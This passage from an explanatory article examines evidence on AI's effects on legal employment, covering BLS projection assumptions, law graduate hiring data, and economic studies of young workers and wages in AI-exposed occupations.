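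Two of the bureau's assumptions limit what its projections can show. It assumes full employment in the target year, so the national total can't show mass unemployment whatever AI does. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Given how quickly AI has improved, this is a serious limitation for occupations that mainly involve working with text. The bureau chose not to guess at larger effects because it had no data on how they would differ between industries.

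In the same month, BLS published a separate ranking that sorts occupations into four categories of AI exposure, from low to very high. The ranking combines five data sources, including Eloundou and colleagues' labels and Anthropic's records of Claude use. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or adoption. It adds that all five sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent, which is Gans and Goldfarb's main objection to such scores.

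### Graduate hiring

If junior lawyers lose out first, the effect should appear in law schools' employment figures before it appears in the national count. Gray and Taylor (2026) of NALP, a legal recruiting and careers association, report in *Employment for the Class of 2025* that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates, about 540 fewer than the year before. This was the first decline since the class of 2014, when those firms hired just over 3,950. Smaller summer programs point to another decline for the class of 2026.

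Gray asks whether this is a correction after several extraordinary years or a structural shift that generative AI is partly driving. For the class of 2025, the timing favors a correction. Large firms hire mostly through summer programs and recruit students about two years before they graduate, so they chose most of this class in 2023, when few firms had useful AI tools. This argument is weaker for later classes.

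Graduates found 7.7 percent fewer jobs, but the class was 7.0 percent smaller, and 92.8 percent of graduates had work, the second-highest rate on record. Federal hiring fell by 37 percent after a government hiring freeze unrelated to AI. The Holloran Center's *Continuing Strong Employment Outcomes for the Class of 2025* counts 29,218 graduates in full-time, long-term jobs that require a bar license, 1,716 fewer than the year before but well above the annual totals of 22,800 to 24,500 from 2015 to 2020.

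Firms are still hiring experienced lawyers. Mehta cites a survey of 141 American and Canadian firms that hired 3,296 lawyers from other employers and 3,039 entry-level associates in 2025. In a separate survey by NALP, hiring of experienced lawyers rose by 16.4 percent that year, though it remained below the levels of 2014 to 2022. Replacing trainees with experienced lawyers would fit the argument about junior lawyers, but firms also hire experienced lawyers when business is good and they need people who can start immediately.

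### Studies of exposed occupations

Economists have also studied AI's effects across many occupations, with conflicting results. In a 2025 paper using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

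*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In a national household survey, this gives −0.127, a relative shortfall of about 12 percent, yet the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

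| Change in employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 0% | +5% | −5 |
| Older workers | +7% | 0% | +7 |
| Young minus older | | | −12 |

No young worker in an exposed job has lost anything in absolute terms, and more than half of the −12 comes from growth among older workers. The measure can still detect a real change in whom employers prefer, but −12 does not mean that 12 percent of young people lost their jobs.

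In a 2025 paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including legal professionals, to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, so a large effect would have been surprising. The study covers the tools of 2023 and 2024, and current models can do much longer tasks.

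*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of actual Claude use. Real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok, who both work for the investment company Apollo, suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding wages down.

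Lawyers don't fit that pattern so far. Their median pay rose 5.6 percent, from $151,160 in May 2024 to $159,670 a year later, while the median for all occupations rose 3.0 percent and paralegals' pay rose 3.1 percent. These figures cover only one year and aren't adjusted for inflation, and an average across hundreds of occupations can easily have exceptions.

The results for young workers also apply less directly to lawyers than to paralegals. Becoming a lawyer in the United States usually takes seven years of study after high school, so few people practice law before they are 25. A sample of workers aged 22 to 25 therefore includes hardly any lawyers, but it includes paralegals, who can start with an associate's degree. To find out whether AI is making it harder to enter the profession, economists would have to follow people in their late twenties, both at firms that have adopted AI and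 at firms that haven't.
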